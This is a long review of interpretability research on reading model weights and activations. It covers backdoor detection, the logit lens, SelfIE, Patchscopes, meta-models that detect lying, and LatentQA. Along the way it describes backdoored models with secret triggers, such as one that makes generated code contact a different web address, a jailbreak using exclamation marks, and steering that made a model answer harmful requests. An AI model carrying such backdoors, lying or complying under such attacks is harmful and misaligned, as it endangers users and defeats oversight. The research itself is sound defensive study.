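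| Backdoor | Best hand-made statistic | Weight oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first token | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same, trained to look normal to the hand-made statistics | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Same, with a much weaker backdoor | 0.445 | 0.774 |
| Trigger at the last token | 0.516 | 0.744 |

The hand-made statistic measures unusual strength in the part of the attention mechanism that the first kind of backdoor uses, so it fails when a backdoor is faint or works another way. The oracle is more consistent, but catching 94% of the standard backdoors meant also flagging 20% of clean networks, which is far too many for a marketplace where nearly every network is clean.

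The claim that the oracle had never seen a backdoor also needs qualifying. One of the training faults made a network favour a particular category whenever a particular token appeared, which is very close to a backdoor with a one-word trigger. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that this is the nearest thing to a backdoor in the training data. They didn't test whether a small classifier trained on the same networks would do as well as a language model.

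General-purpose models can read some weights without special training. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated a study in which Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text. Kundu used Claude Opus 5.5 and added controls, including ten untrained networks, all of which Claude recognised as untrained. When given the 13,586 weights of a network that had learned to play an Atari game, Claude named the game correctly in 14 of 20 attempts. Its correct answers covered three of the four games.

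Claude was much worse at identifying training data. Three language models with about 7 million weights each had learned from Python code, romanised Japanese and English, and Claude answered "English" all 15 times. It seems to have guessed the most likely answer. But in the same 15 runs it correctly found the attention head that copies earlier text, which can be identified from the weights alone.

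The two studies got different results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each gave a language model two fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 270M, one honest and one sycophantic, and asked it which was which. When given only the weights, Astra failed in all four attempts and Claude succeeded in all six. The networks and set-ups differed, so this doesn't show that Claude is better at the task in general.

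Picking out the backdoored model from a pair is also much easier than judging whether a single model has a backdoor. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which a language model picked the backdoored one of a pair 17 times out of 17, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when given each one alone. Buyers of a fine-tuned model rarely have a matching model without the backdoor to compare it with.

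Bulut's solution is to do most of the reading with a fixed script. The script subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and lists, on one page, the words that the change affects most. A language model then reads the page along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. In the main test, a secret phrase makes Gemma 3 270M write code that contacts a web address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". One revealing row on the page shows that the fine-tuning makes "invalid" more likely where the model is about to write "test".

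It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut removed the rows that pointed to a backdoor, it flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on that evidence. But a short rule-based script that read the same page had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, against 92.8% for the method, and the difference was not statistically significant. The method missed all 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters and all 12 that changed a single character of the address.

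The result that most weakens the case for weight reading came from an alternative that takes little compute. Bulut ran the original and the fine-tuned model on six example tasks and listed the words that had become more likely. Given this list, the same language model caught 46 of the 47 backdoors, and 41 of the 48 in adapters. The person checking the model doesn't know the secret phrase, so these backdoors must have slightly affected the model's predictions even without it. A more careful attacker might be able to prevent this, but Bulut didn't test that.

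### Weights compared with activations

The case for reading weights is strongest when nobody knows which input triggers the backdoor. Activations come from particular texts, and if none of those texts contains the trigger, the activations may show no sign of the backdoor. Atkinson makes the same point about probes and SAEs, which can miss behaviour that appears only under a rare combination of conditions. Kabra and colleagues cite the extreme case of backdoors built with cryptography so that no efficient search can find an input that sets them off. They have not tested their own oracle on this kind of backdoor.

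Activations, unlike weights, might reveal a lie in a particular reply. Even for lasting traits, running the model can help. Astra couldn't identify the sycophantic Gemma model from its weights, but did so in all three pairs once it could see the models' attention patterns on prompts Astra had written.

An activation vector is also smaller than a network's full set of weights. Kabra and colleagues expect that injecting all of a network's weights into a language model will take too much compute once the network has more than a few million weights. An activation vector from one layer and token fits into a single placeholder in another model's prompt, even if the target model has billions of weights.

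## Putting activations into another model's prompt: SelfIE, Patchscopes and the 2024 meta-model experiment

GPT-4 received the activations of GPT-2's neurons as numbers in its prompt. Researchers can instead give a model a whole activation vector by overwriting one of the vectors it computes for its prompt tokens. This method generalises an older technique that translates a model's middle-layer activations into words from its own vocabulary. Two groups published the method in early 2024, and a third then used it to train a small language model to answer questions about a larger one.

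### The logit lens

As its last step, a language model multiplies the final residual-stream vector by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies this last step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

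$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix and LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model applies before its last step anyway. Suppose the vector at "was" in "It was terrible!" is (2, 1) after some middle layer, and the vocabulary has only three tokens. Without the rescaling, and with invented columns, the lens gives:

| Token | Column of the matrix | Logit | Probability |
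|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.87 |
| good | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.12 |
| film | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.02 |

If the same calculation a few layers earlier ranked "good" first, the model's prediction, as measured by the lens, changed in between.

The trick can work because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a vector from the middle of the network may already be in roughly the right form for the last step. In GPT-2, the lens's predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one from layer to layer. But Belrose and colleagues got nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, and in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token. The lens is also systematically biased towards some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo, its average token probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits.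 For comparison, those of a small and a large Pythia model differed from each other by only 0.0068 bits.

They attribute much of this to drift, where different layers encode the same information in somewhat different ways. Their remedy, the tuned lens, replaces each layer's vector $h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ before the last step, using a matrix and a bias vector learned separately for every layer. These are trained to bring the result closer to the model's own final prediction, without outside labels, so the correction is unlikely to learn facts that the model doesn't have. The tuned lens greatly reduced both the bias and the errors.

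Either way, the output is a set of probabilities for one token. A lens applied at the exclamation mark in "It was terrible!" might show "I" or "The" as the most likely next word, even if the vector also encodes that the speaker hated a film.

### A vector in place of a word

To get whole sentences out of a vector, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, and Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, both had a language model continue a prompt that contains the vector. For the sample sentence, the procedure would be:

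1. Run the target model on "It was terrible!" and save the vector at "!" after, say, layer 40.
2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder token and a request, such as "X Please repeat the previous message".
3. Run a model on the second prompt and, at a chosen layer, overwrite the vector at X with the saved one.
4. Let the model write its answer token by token, with the saved vector in place throughout.

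After this overwriting, called injection, the remaining layers process the vector as if the model had computed it from a word in the prompt. The request refers to a message, and only the activation is in the message's place, so a model that follows the request will put the activation's content into words.

Chen and colleagues mostly used the chat model LLaMA-2-70B for both passes. They repeated the placeholder five times, injected the vector at layer 3, and wrote the opening of the model's reply themselves: "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". Injecting before layer 20 generally gave better answers than later injection. A late injection probably leaves too few layers for attention to carry the information from the placeholder to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

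None of this requires training if the same model does both passes. The vector has the right length, the later layers already process vectors from the same residual stream, and the model has already learned to repeat and summarise messages. The one uncertainty is whether the model can interpret a vector from layer 40 at layer 3. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that it can, because all layers write to the same running sum. The drift that Belrose and colleagues measured is a reason to doubt this, and the main argument in favor is that the answers are right more often than chance.

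Injecting the vector at the layer it came from would avoid the mismatch, but the words that follow can still attend to the placeholder's own vectors in all the layers below. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that this contaminates longer answers when the vector is injected at a late layer.

In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), researchers from AE Studio and Princeton improved on the untrained method by training small adapters that change the vector before injection. About 85% of the improvement came from a bias, a single learned vector that the adapter adds to every activation. Because the bias is always the same, it can't carry information about any particular activation. It seems more likely to help by moving activations into a range that the model handles well. More flexible adapters transferred less well to new datasets, and the most flexible kind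 overfitted badly on SAE features.

Injection also works for a direction that isn't an activation from any particular text. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) gave a model the question "What does X mean?" and replaced X with the direction of an SAE feature. They report explanations comparable to Neuronpedia's. A direction has no natural length, so they had to choose a scale to multiply it by. SAEExplainer builds on this method.

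### What SelfIE could read

The one large test of SelfIE with known answers used TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. Each passage describes a series of actions that leaves an object in one of two states, such as a chest being open or closed. Chen and colleagues took the vector at the object's last mention in each of 3,400 passages, injected it, and asked LLaMA to choose between the two states. LLaMA chose the correct state 60% to 80% of the time, and did better with vectors from later layers. A linear probe needed about 100 labelled examples to do as well.

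Guessing between the two states at random would be right half the time, so the lower end of that range is not impressive. The passage also states or implies the answer, so text inversion could explain the correct choices. The result still shows that an untrained reader can get some specific information from a single vector.

The LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored worse than the one with 70 billion, largely because they often ignored the instruction to choose a state. The smallest model gave some other answer 27% of the time, the middle one 18%, and the largest 4%. When they did pick a state, all three were about equally accurate. A low score from a small reader model may therefore be weak evidence about what the activation contains.

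Most of the other examples have no known answer to check SelfIE's descriptions against. In one, LLaMA had to give a one-word response to a trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save others, and it answered yes. When the prompt also asked for reasons, the answer changed, so the stated reasons can't explain the yes. SelfIE's descriptions of the activations suggested that the model was conforming to majority opinion. In another example, a string of exclamation marks got LLaMA to comply with a harmful request. The description of an early layer mentioned urgency, and those of later layers mentioned a user in crisis. The plausibility of these explanations doesn't show that they are right, because a fluent model asked to summarise a vector will write something plausible whether or not it is accurate.

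Chen and colleagues have a partial check for this. A model that has written "Mount Everest" can easily go on to "is a popular tourist attraction" from general knowledge, even if the activation holds nothing about tourism. They therefore give each word $t_i$ of a description a relevancy score,

$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

where $I$ is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ the description so far, and $h$ the injected vector. The right-hand term is the probability of the same word when the ordinary placeholder is left alone. With invented numbers, "Everest" might have a probability of 0.80 with the vector and 0.01 without it, for a score of 0.79. "Attraction", coming after "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", might have 0.62 and 0.60, for a score of 0.02. The score separates words that depend on the activation from words that merely follow from earlier words. It can't tell a correct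 reading from an incorrect one, since a misread vector also changes the probabilities.

Their editing experiments are better evidence. They told LLaMA to value humans above aliens, and it put humans first in all 100 test scenarios. They then adjusted the weights of layer 6 to move its output towards a vector that SelfIE described in terms of equality. After two small updates, LLaMA gave humans and aliens equal weight in 96 of the scenarios. The same edit with randomly chosen vectors had this effect in only one. The description evidently helped them find a vector that affects this behaviour.

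A second kind of edit used the descriptions as a training signal. Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA how to build a petrol bomb, had it judge whether the descriptions of its layer 15 activations mentioned anything harmful, and trained that layer to avoid the activations whose descriptions did. After eight updates on this one question, an attack tested on 388 other requests got harmful answers to 4% of them, down from 89%. The edited model still correctly answered 96% of the factual questions it had answered correctly before.

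### Patchscopes and its settings

Ghandeharioun and colleagues treat injection as a family of methods. A user chooses the second prompt, the position in it, the layer, the model that runs it, and a function $f$ that adapts the vector:

$$\bar{h}^{\,\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f\big(h^{\ell}_{i}\big)$$

Here $h^{\ell}_{i}$ is the target model's vector at layer $\ell$ and token $i$, and it replaces the receiving model's vector at layer $\ell^*$ and position $i^*$. The formula gives the logit lens when $\ell^*$ is the last layer and $f$ leaves the vector unchanged. No layers remain to combine the vector with the second prompt, so the prompt has no effect. The tuned lens has the same settings, except that $f$ is its learned correction. If $f$ always returns zero, the formula describes the standard way of disabling part of a network.

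Besides classifying older methods, Patchscopes allows new ones, because researchers can change the second prompt. To find out which token a middle layer is about to predict, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote a prompt that lists a few random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, and ends with the placeholder. The model continues the pattern by naming the token that the injected vector represents. In four models, from layer 10 upwards, this method matched the model's final prediction more often than the logit lens or the tuned lens did. In the first ten layers, all the methods did poorly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead.

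They also compared injection with probes on facts and everyday knowledge. The prompt "The largest city in x", with the vector for "States" from a sentence about the United States at x, should lead the model to write "New York City". They tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on 12 such relations, and trained a separate linear probe for each. These are half of the results:

| Relation | Probe | Injection |
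|---|---|---|
| Food from a country | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| A company's chief executive | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| A country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Outside color of a fruit | 35.5% | 71.0% |
| Sport that an athlete plays | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Category that an object belongs to | 65.6% | 54.8% |

Injection was significantly better than the probe on six of the twelve relations and significantly worse on one, the category of an object. But the comparison favored injection. Half of the relations had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe to choose among many companies or currencies. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also injected each vector at every layer in turn and counted the example as correct if any of the resulting texts contained the answer within 20 tokens, whereas the probe made only one prediction per example.

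More importantly, probing and injection measure different things. A probe for currencies can only succeed if the vector for a country already contains something that separates one currency from another. With injection, the vector only has to identify the country. If it identifies Japan, the receiving model can answer a prompt about the currency using what it learned in training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the injection can add information in this way. They can guarantee only that nothing else from the original text gets in, because the receiving model is never given that text. A correct answer therefore shows that the information can be recovered with the receiving model's help, which is weaker than showing that the activation contains it.

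The same uncertainty affects the paper's most vivid example. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran the chat model Vicuna 13B on the name "Diana, Princess of Wales", took the vector at the last word from successive layers, and injected each into a prompt made of names followed by short descriptions:

| Layer | What the model's description refers to |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
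| 4 | A title for queens and queens consort |
| 5 | A title for the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Charles |

In the early layers, the vector at "Wales" apparently stands for the country, and attention then brings in the rest of the name word by word. With "Alexander the Great", the descriptions were of Great Britain and the Great Depression before they were of Alexander. A probe could hardly have found this, because nobody would have thought to include the Great Depression among its labels. But the prompt doesn't contain Diana's dates. Vicuna may have retrieved them by layer 6 of the original run or only while writing the description, and the output would look the same either way.

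The trend held for 400 well-known and obscure names. The descriptions became more similar to the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles over the first five layers, then slowly less similar, possibly because of contamination from the placeholder. They were much worse for obscure names, as one would expect of a method that relies on the receiving model's knowledge.

Injection can also correct a model's answer. Vicuna often fails on questions such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic, even when it can name both the company and its chief executive. It answered 20% of 46 such questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 50% when Ghandeharioun and colleagues moved the vector that should stand for the company to the place where the rest of the question needs it, compared with 36% when they asked the model to think step by step. They again counted a question as solved if any combination of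 layers worked, and they knew in advance where each half of the question began, so they present this as a demonstration rather than a competitor to step-by-step reasoning. The result does show that the later layers can use the moved vector.

Someone has to choose all these settings, and Google PAIR, the Google group that published an introduction to Patchscopes, points out that finding a good prompt and position takes human judgement. A bad result may therefore come from a badly worded prompt.

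Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tried injecting a small model's vectors into a larger one, which might describe them better. The two models don't share a residual stream, so the researchers had to learn a function $f$ that maps vectors from one to the other. Vicuna 13B then generally described Vicuna 7B's activations better than Vicuna 7B did. The method helped less for the Pythia models, because the smaller Pythia was already better at describing activations. The researchers tested only pairs within the same model family and left other pairings to future work.

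### Training phi-2 to read Llama

Costarelli and colleagues tried such a pairing later in 2024. Their target model was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their meta-model was Microsoft's phi-2, which has 2.7 billion weights and comes from a different model family.

Costarelli and colleagues list as forerunners the meta-models of Langosco and colleagues, backdoor detectors that query whole networks, and an autoencoder trained on the weights of many networks. They name SelfIE and Patchscopes as the closest earlier work on the mechanism, and base their set-up on SelfIE. They add training to it and test whether that training carries over to a behaviour it left out.

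Each example starts with a prompt that makes Llama behave in a particular way. For negative sentiment, the prompt contains several hostile remarks about a film, written as if Llama had made them, and asks Llama to continue. Costarelli and colleagues run Llama once on this prompt and save one token's vector from every fourth layer, which would make eight vectors for a model with 32 layers. They give phi-2 a yes-or-no question about the behaviour next to a row of placeholders, and replace the placeholders with the saved vectors just before phi-2's first layer. They then fine-tune phi-2 to answer correctly, while keeping Llama's weights fixed.

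SelfIE needed no training because the model reading the vector had also produced it, but here phi-2 has to learn to interpret Llama's activations. The 200th number in one of Llama's vectors has nothing to do with the 200th number in one of phi-2's, and Llama's vectors have 4,096 entries while phi-2's have 2,560. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers fitted one to the other. A common solution is a learned matrix, which for these sizes would hold about 10.5 million numbers. If they used one, it could account for a good part of what the training achieved, as the 2026 adapters suggest.

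The training questions came from four datasets:

- 67,300 film reviews with positive or negative labels
- 58,000 Reddit comments with labels for 28 emotions
- product reviews in six languages, with questions about the language
- the same product reviews, with questions about their sentiment

The test was on lying, which appears in none of them. It used 380 questions from an earlier lie-detection study, about things Llama couldn't know from its training, such as facts about a fictional character. The prompt supplied the correct answer, so a false statement from Llama would be a lie rather than a mistake. In all the datasets, "yes" was the right answer exactly half the time.

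| Phi-2's training | Accuracy on lying |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.2 |
| Film-review sentiment | 0.75 |
| Sentiment, emotions and language | About 0.5 |
| All four datasets | About 0.65 |

### What the scores can support

Untrained phi-2's score of 0.2 is strange for a question with two equally likely answers, though Costarelli and colleagues present the rise from it as a drastic improvement. Random guessing on 380 such questions will almost always score between 0.45 and 0.55, and so will a model that always says yes. Untrained phi-2 could have scored 0.2 by answering nearly every question and getting most of them wrong. But then reversing its answers would have given 0.8, better than phi-2 did after training on sentiment. That is hard to believe of a model that had never seen one of Llama's vectors.

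It is much more likely that phi-2 often said neither yes nor no. If it did this on 60% of the questions and guessed on the rest, it would score 0.2. The smallest LLaMA model in the SelfIE experiments failed in the same way on more than a quarter of its questions, even though it was a chat model reading its own activations. Costarelli and colleagues suggest a future experiment in which a meta-model is trained to say "yes" or "no" before any other training. This would have separated learning the answer format from learning to read activations.

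The sensible baseline is therefore 0.5. Training on film reviews improved on it by 25 percentage points, while training on sentiment, emotions and language together gave no improvement.

A score of 0.75 on 380 questions is too high to be explained by a lucky choice of questions. It could still depend on luck in training, and each result is the average of only two runs, too few to estimate how much scores vary from run to run. The gap of about 0.10 between sentiment alone and all four datasets could easily be noise. The researchers also tried many combinations of datasets, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

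The researchers report that scores generally rose as they added datasets, though not steadily, and suggest that some datasets may interfere with others. With phi-2, the language identification data had been neutral or slightly harmful. When they repeated the experiment with InternLM2.5-7B, training on that data, alone or with film reviews, gave the lowest scores of any trained model, but adding the multilingual sentiment data to either produced the two highest. (The caption of the results chart gives InternLM as the meta-model, while the text compares it with Llama, which had been the target.) The multilingual sentiment data helped in both experiments.

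With phi-2, the best results came from training on film-review sentiment, multilingual sentiment, or both, which suggests that the meta-model may not have been detecting lies. Training only on questions about sentiment gives a meta-model little need to use the question. It may have learned to answer yes for one kind of activation and no for another, and continued to do so when the question was about lying. If the prompts that made Llama lie differed from the honest ones in tone, or in anything else that correlates with sentiment, such a model could score well above 0.5 without distinguishing lies from honest answers. Many lie-detection probes tested since then turned out to depend on the wording of the prompt in this way.

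Llama's vectors come from a single pass over the prompt, before it writes its next reply, so any information they contain about lying comes from the prompt. Costarelli and colleagues didn't test how well a model would do by reading that prompt as text, a comparison that became central to the later work on LatentQA.

They claim that meta-models generalise to new behaviours better than probes, but their results section contains no scores for probes. They could have tested this with little extra work by training a linear probe on the same film reviews and the same Llama vectors, then applying it unchanged to the 380 lying examples. If the probe also scored around 0.75, phi-2 would have contributed nothing beyond what a plain sentiment detector can do.

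## LatentQA and the test of where its answers come from

Phi-2 could answer only yes or no about Llama's activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, December 2024) presented a meta-model that answers open questions, such as "What is the assistant's persona?", in its own words. LatentQA is also the paper's name for the task, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) is its method of training a model to do it. The final version appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

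It is harder to tell where the information comes from when a meta-model gives open-ended answers. Suppose a target model processes the words "My name is Alice", and the meta-model, asked which country Alice comes from, answers "Norway". The target may have learned this association in training, and the meta-model may have found it in the activations. But the meta-model is also a language model, so it might have recovered only the name "Alice" and supplied the country from its own training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. They tested LatentQA and Patchscopes and found that a common benchmark for both can't distinguish these cases.

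### Making questions with known answers

Pan and colleagues start the target model's prompt with a control, which is an instruction or a piece of information, and ask questions about it, so the answers are already known. An ordinary user message follows the control. In one example, the control is an instruction to show some triumphant hubris in the next reply. The user then mentions being hesitant about ambitious goals, and the model replies with a boast that it surpassed its last goal without breaking a sweat. Without a control, the model answers most prompts in its default style, which leaves little to ask about.

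The researchers wrote a few controls by hand. OpenAI's o1-preview model then added thousands more, expanded each one into a short dialogue, and wrote questions and answers about it. For the boastful model, one question is how it will talk about past difficulties, and the answer is that it will treat overcoming them as almost second nature. The control sets a goal in 4,670 of the dataset's 16,732 examples and a persona in 3,359. In the other 8,703, it supplies the information that the questions are about, such as a story.

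Early versions of the meta-model often failed on new kinds of examples, partly because the meta-model could simply read the control's words from the vectors at those words. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore withhold these vectors and provide only the ones from the user's message, or from the message and the reply. These later vectors still contain some information about the control because attention has moved it forward. In Alice's case, this would be like removing the vectors for "Alice comes from Norway" and keeping those for the next sentence.

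Withholding vectors prevents word-by-word copying, but the correct answer still follows from the prompt. o1-preview wrote the answers without seeing any activations. It also wrote the replies, because it followed the controls better than the target model did. The abstract that ICLR lists for *LatentQA* accordingly calls the data "pseudo-labeled". A meta-model could do very well in training by reconstructing the control and inferring the answer from it, as any reader would. Training rewards this because more than half of the examples are about information stated in the prompt.

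### Latent Interpretation Tuning

The meta-model starts as a copy of the target model, which is Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the main experiments. The target's vectors from layer 15 replace placeholders in front of the question. SelfIE used a single vector, while LIT typically uses one for each of about 50 tokens, or roughly 200,000 numbers in total. LoRA fine-tuning then lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid A, q, a_{<t})$$

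where $A$ stands for the activations, $q$ for the question and $a_t$ for the answer's $t$-th token. If the meta-model gives "Like", "a" and "pirate" probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss for that answer is 0.69 + 0.11 + 0.22 = 1.02.

Pan and colleagues compared 25 combinations of layers. Reading from layer 15 and inserting at layer 0 gave the lowest loss on new examples, 1.013. Inserting at layer 30 raised the loss to 1.269, and late injection had also made SelfIE's answers worse. Reading from layer 0 gave a loss of 1.165, not much worse than the lowest, so much of the loss may depend on general phrasing and individual words rather than on anything the target model computes in its middle layers.

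### Hidden personas, facts and steering

In one experiment, the target model has a hidden instruction to pretend to be a famous person or character while it responds to everyday requests. The meta-model gets only the activations from the user's messages and answers a question about the persona. In a harder version, all 25 candidates are scientists and the question is about the assistant's most famous discovery. GPT-4 then picks a name from the list based on the answers. If it picks wrongly, it gets another dialogue to use. None of the personas were in the training data.

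GPT-4, which read the whole conversation including the replies, was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than LIT at identifying the persona on the easier list and 18.7 points less accurate on the scientists. SelfIE was more than 75 points less accurate than LIT on both. LIT's accuracy on the scientists rose with model size, from 12% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 92% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

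In one case, the target model was posing as Claude Shannon, and its replies hinted at codebreaking, which would also fit Alan Turing. The meta-model gave details specific to Shannon, so LIT clearly got information from the activations that the visible conversation didn't reveal. But Shannon's name was in the target's full prompt, which anyone auditing their own model could read.

The other reading test reuses facts from the Patchscopes experiments, such as a country's currency. Over six types of fact, LIT was right 70% of the time on average, compared with 38% for linear probes and 32% for Patchscopes. The comparison with probes is weaker than it looks, because Pan and colleagues reused the probe scores from the Patchscopes paper, and those scores are for an older model, GPT-J.

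LIT can also change the target model. Pan and colleagues write a question and the answer they want, such as "How will the model speak?" and "Like a pirate". They compute how the activations would have to change to make the meta-model more likely to give that answer, and adjust the target's weights accordingly. On a test of social stereotypes, this reduced the share of sentence pairs in which the target found the stereotyped version more likely from 64.3% to 60.9%, where 50% would mean no overall preference. Training on labelled examples with DPO did about as well, at 61.7%. Steering the target towards a rogue scientist or hacker made it give harmful answers to all 30 harmful requests and to 87% of 30 harmless ones, while plain prompting produced no harmful answers to either set.

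Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-model may hallucinate, but they trust it anyway because a hallucinating model couldn't do so well on the reading tests and because the steering works. The steering is decent evidence that the meta-model responds to parts of the activations that affect the target's behaviour. The reading tests are weaker evidence because, as with Patchscopes, the meta-model may be supplying the facts itself.

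### The same questions without any activations

Li and colleagues tested this possibility. They call information privileged if it can be obtained from a model's internal state but not from outside the model, for example by prompting it. If the fact questions required privileged information, a model without access to the activations should do worse on them.

They trained LIT on Pan and colleagues' data and ran it and Patchscopes on the six relations. They then gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, with no activations. An answer counted as correct if it appeared within the first 20 tokens. The last column of these results for Llama 3.1 8B belongs to a second experiment, in which the text comes from a reconstruction:

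| Relation | LIT | Patchscopes | Original text only | Rebuilt text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country and food | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product and company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star and constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
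| **Average** | **0.64** | **0.38** | **0.64** | **0.64** |

LIT and the text-only model tied at 0.64. On a second model, Ministral 8B, the text-only version scored 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

LIT did significantly better on the two questions about athletes. This could be because the activations contain something extra, or simply because LIT has learned to answer briefly, while ordinary chat models tend to be wordy and may not reach the answer within 20 tokens. The Patchscopes average is also unstable. It rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same code sequentially instead of on parallel processors. Pan and colleagues' average for LIT was also higher, at 0.70, but they didn't compare it with a text-only model.

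If both models' weights store the fact that Alice comes from Norway, the words "My name is Alice" are enough to answer the question. This is nearly always the case in LatentQA's fact test, because the meta-model is a copy of the target and stores the same facts. LIT could therefore get these scores by recovering only the input text from the activations, so the scores are not evidence that it recovers anything more. The tie doesn't prove that it recovers only the text, either.

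### Rebuilding the text from the activations

The text-only model's one advantage over LIT was that it could see the original words. To test whether LIT could in principle recover them, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama to reconstruct a text from its layer 15 activations. The training data were 8.8 million passages of web text and included none of the test questions.

The reconstructions were almost perfect when they were made from the vectors of all tokens, which LIT gets. They scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. With only the last token's vector, which Patchscopes gets, the best score was 13. These reconstructions often kept the structure but got details wrong. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

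Li and colleagues then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the rebuilt text. Llama matched or beat LIT on four relations and did worse on the two about athletes, just as it had with the original text (see the last column of the table). The single-vector reconstructions did worse than Patchscopes on half of the relations, but Patchscopes gets a separate attempt at each of the receiving model's 32 layers. When Li and colleagues restricted Patchscopes to one source layer and one attempt, it did worse than the better reconstruction model on five of the six relations.

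So text inversion could account for LIT's results on facts. This doesn't show that LIT works that way, because two methods can reach the same answers differently. Li and colleagues also didn't repeat the hidden-persona test in their reconstruction experiment. In that test, LIT never gets the vectors for the words that name the persona, so attention must have carried the persona into the later vectors. LIT was therefore doing more than reading back the words at each position, although the information still came from the prompt.

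*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) explicitly uses text inversion as its method. One model reconstructs the text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions using only the reconstruction. This approach can't find anything beyond the text, but a user can read the reconstruction and see what the answer was based on.

### Giving the two models different memories

To separate the target's knowledge from the meta-model's, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and favourites such as a food, a sport and a board game. They fine-tuned target models on about 36,000 biographies and interviews about these people, which the meta-model never saw. The target then processed "My name is" followed by one of the names, and the meta-model had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for [name]".

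There were three versions. In the first, the details fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan. In the second, Li and colleagues shuffled the details, and he comes from France. In the third, both the names and the details are made up, such as Gravos Brixuna from Veloria. These are the results for the country question on Llama:

| What the target had learned | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
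|---|---|---|---|
| A country that fits the name | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| A shuffled country | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| An invented country | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The drop from 0.72 to 0.03 suggests that LIT got the higher score by guessing from the names, and a further check strongly supports this. For the target that had learned shuffled facts, Li and colleagues compared LIT's answers with the countries that fit the names, and 94% matched. If that target had learned that Alice comes from Norway, LIT would most likely have given a country that suits the name, perhaps England.

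LIT named the fitting country more often for the target that had learned a different one (0.94) than for the target that had learned it (0.72). If LIT had been reading the target's knowledge, the second score should have been higher.

Patchscopes seemed to do better on some shuffled details, scoring 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. But there are few common sports and games, and Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question. An ordinary model that saw only the text scored 0.19 on both with as many attempts.

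The test may be too harsh. The target with invented facts correctly completed sentences about where a person is from 86% of the time, so it had learned the countries. But it may retrieve a person's country only when the text calls for it, in which case its activations on "My name is Gravos Brixuna" would not have contained the country for LIT to find. LIT also had to write words it had never seen, such as "Veloria", and it had learned to read an ordinary Llama rather than one with new facts. Barez and colleagues list generalising beyond the training data among LatentQA's main difficulties.

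Li and colleagues partly address the worry that the information was missing from the vectors. In an extended version with 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers per question, they trained linear probes on the target's layer 15 vectors. The probes were right 18% to 38% of the time for people outside their training data. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time if the answers were equally common. The vectors therefore probably contained some information about these people, but not much that a linear probe could use.

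None of this excuses LIT's answers about the shuffled facts. "France" is an ordinary word, and if the activations didn't contain the country, a reliable meta-model should have answered that it couldn't tell. LIT gave a plausible country instead, and a user couldn't have known that it came from the wrong model.

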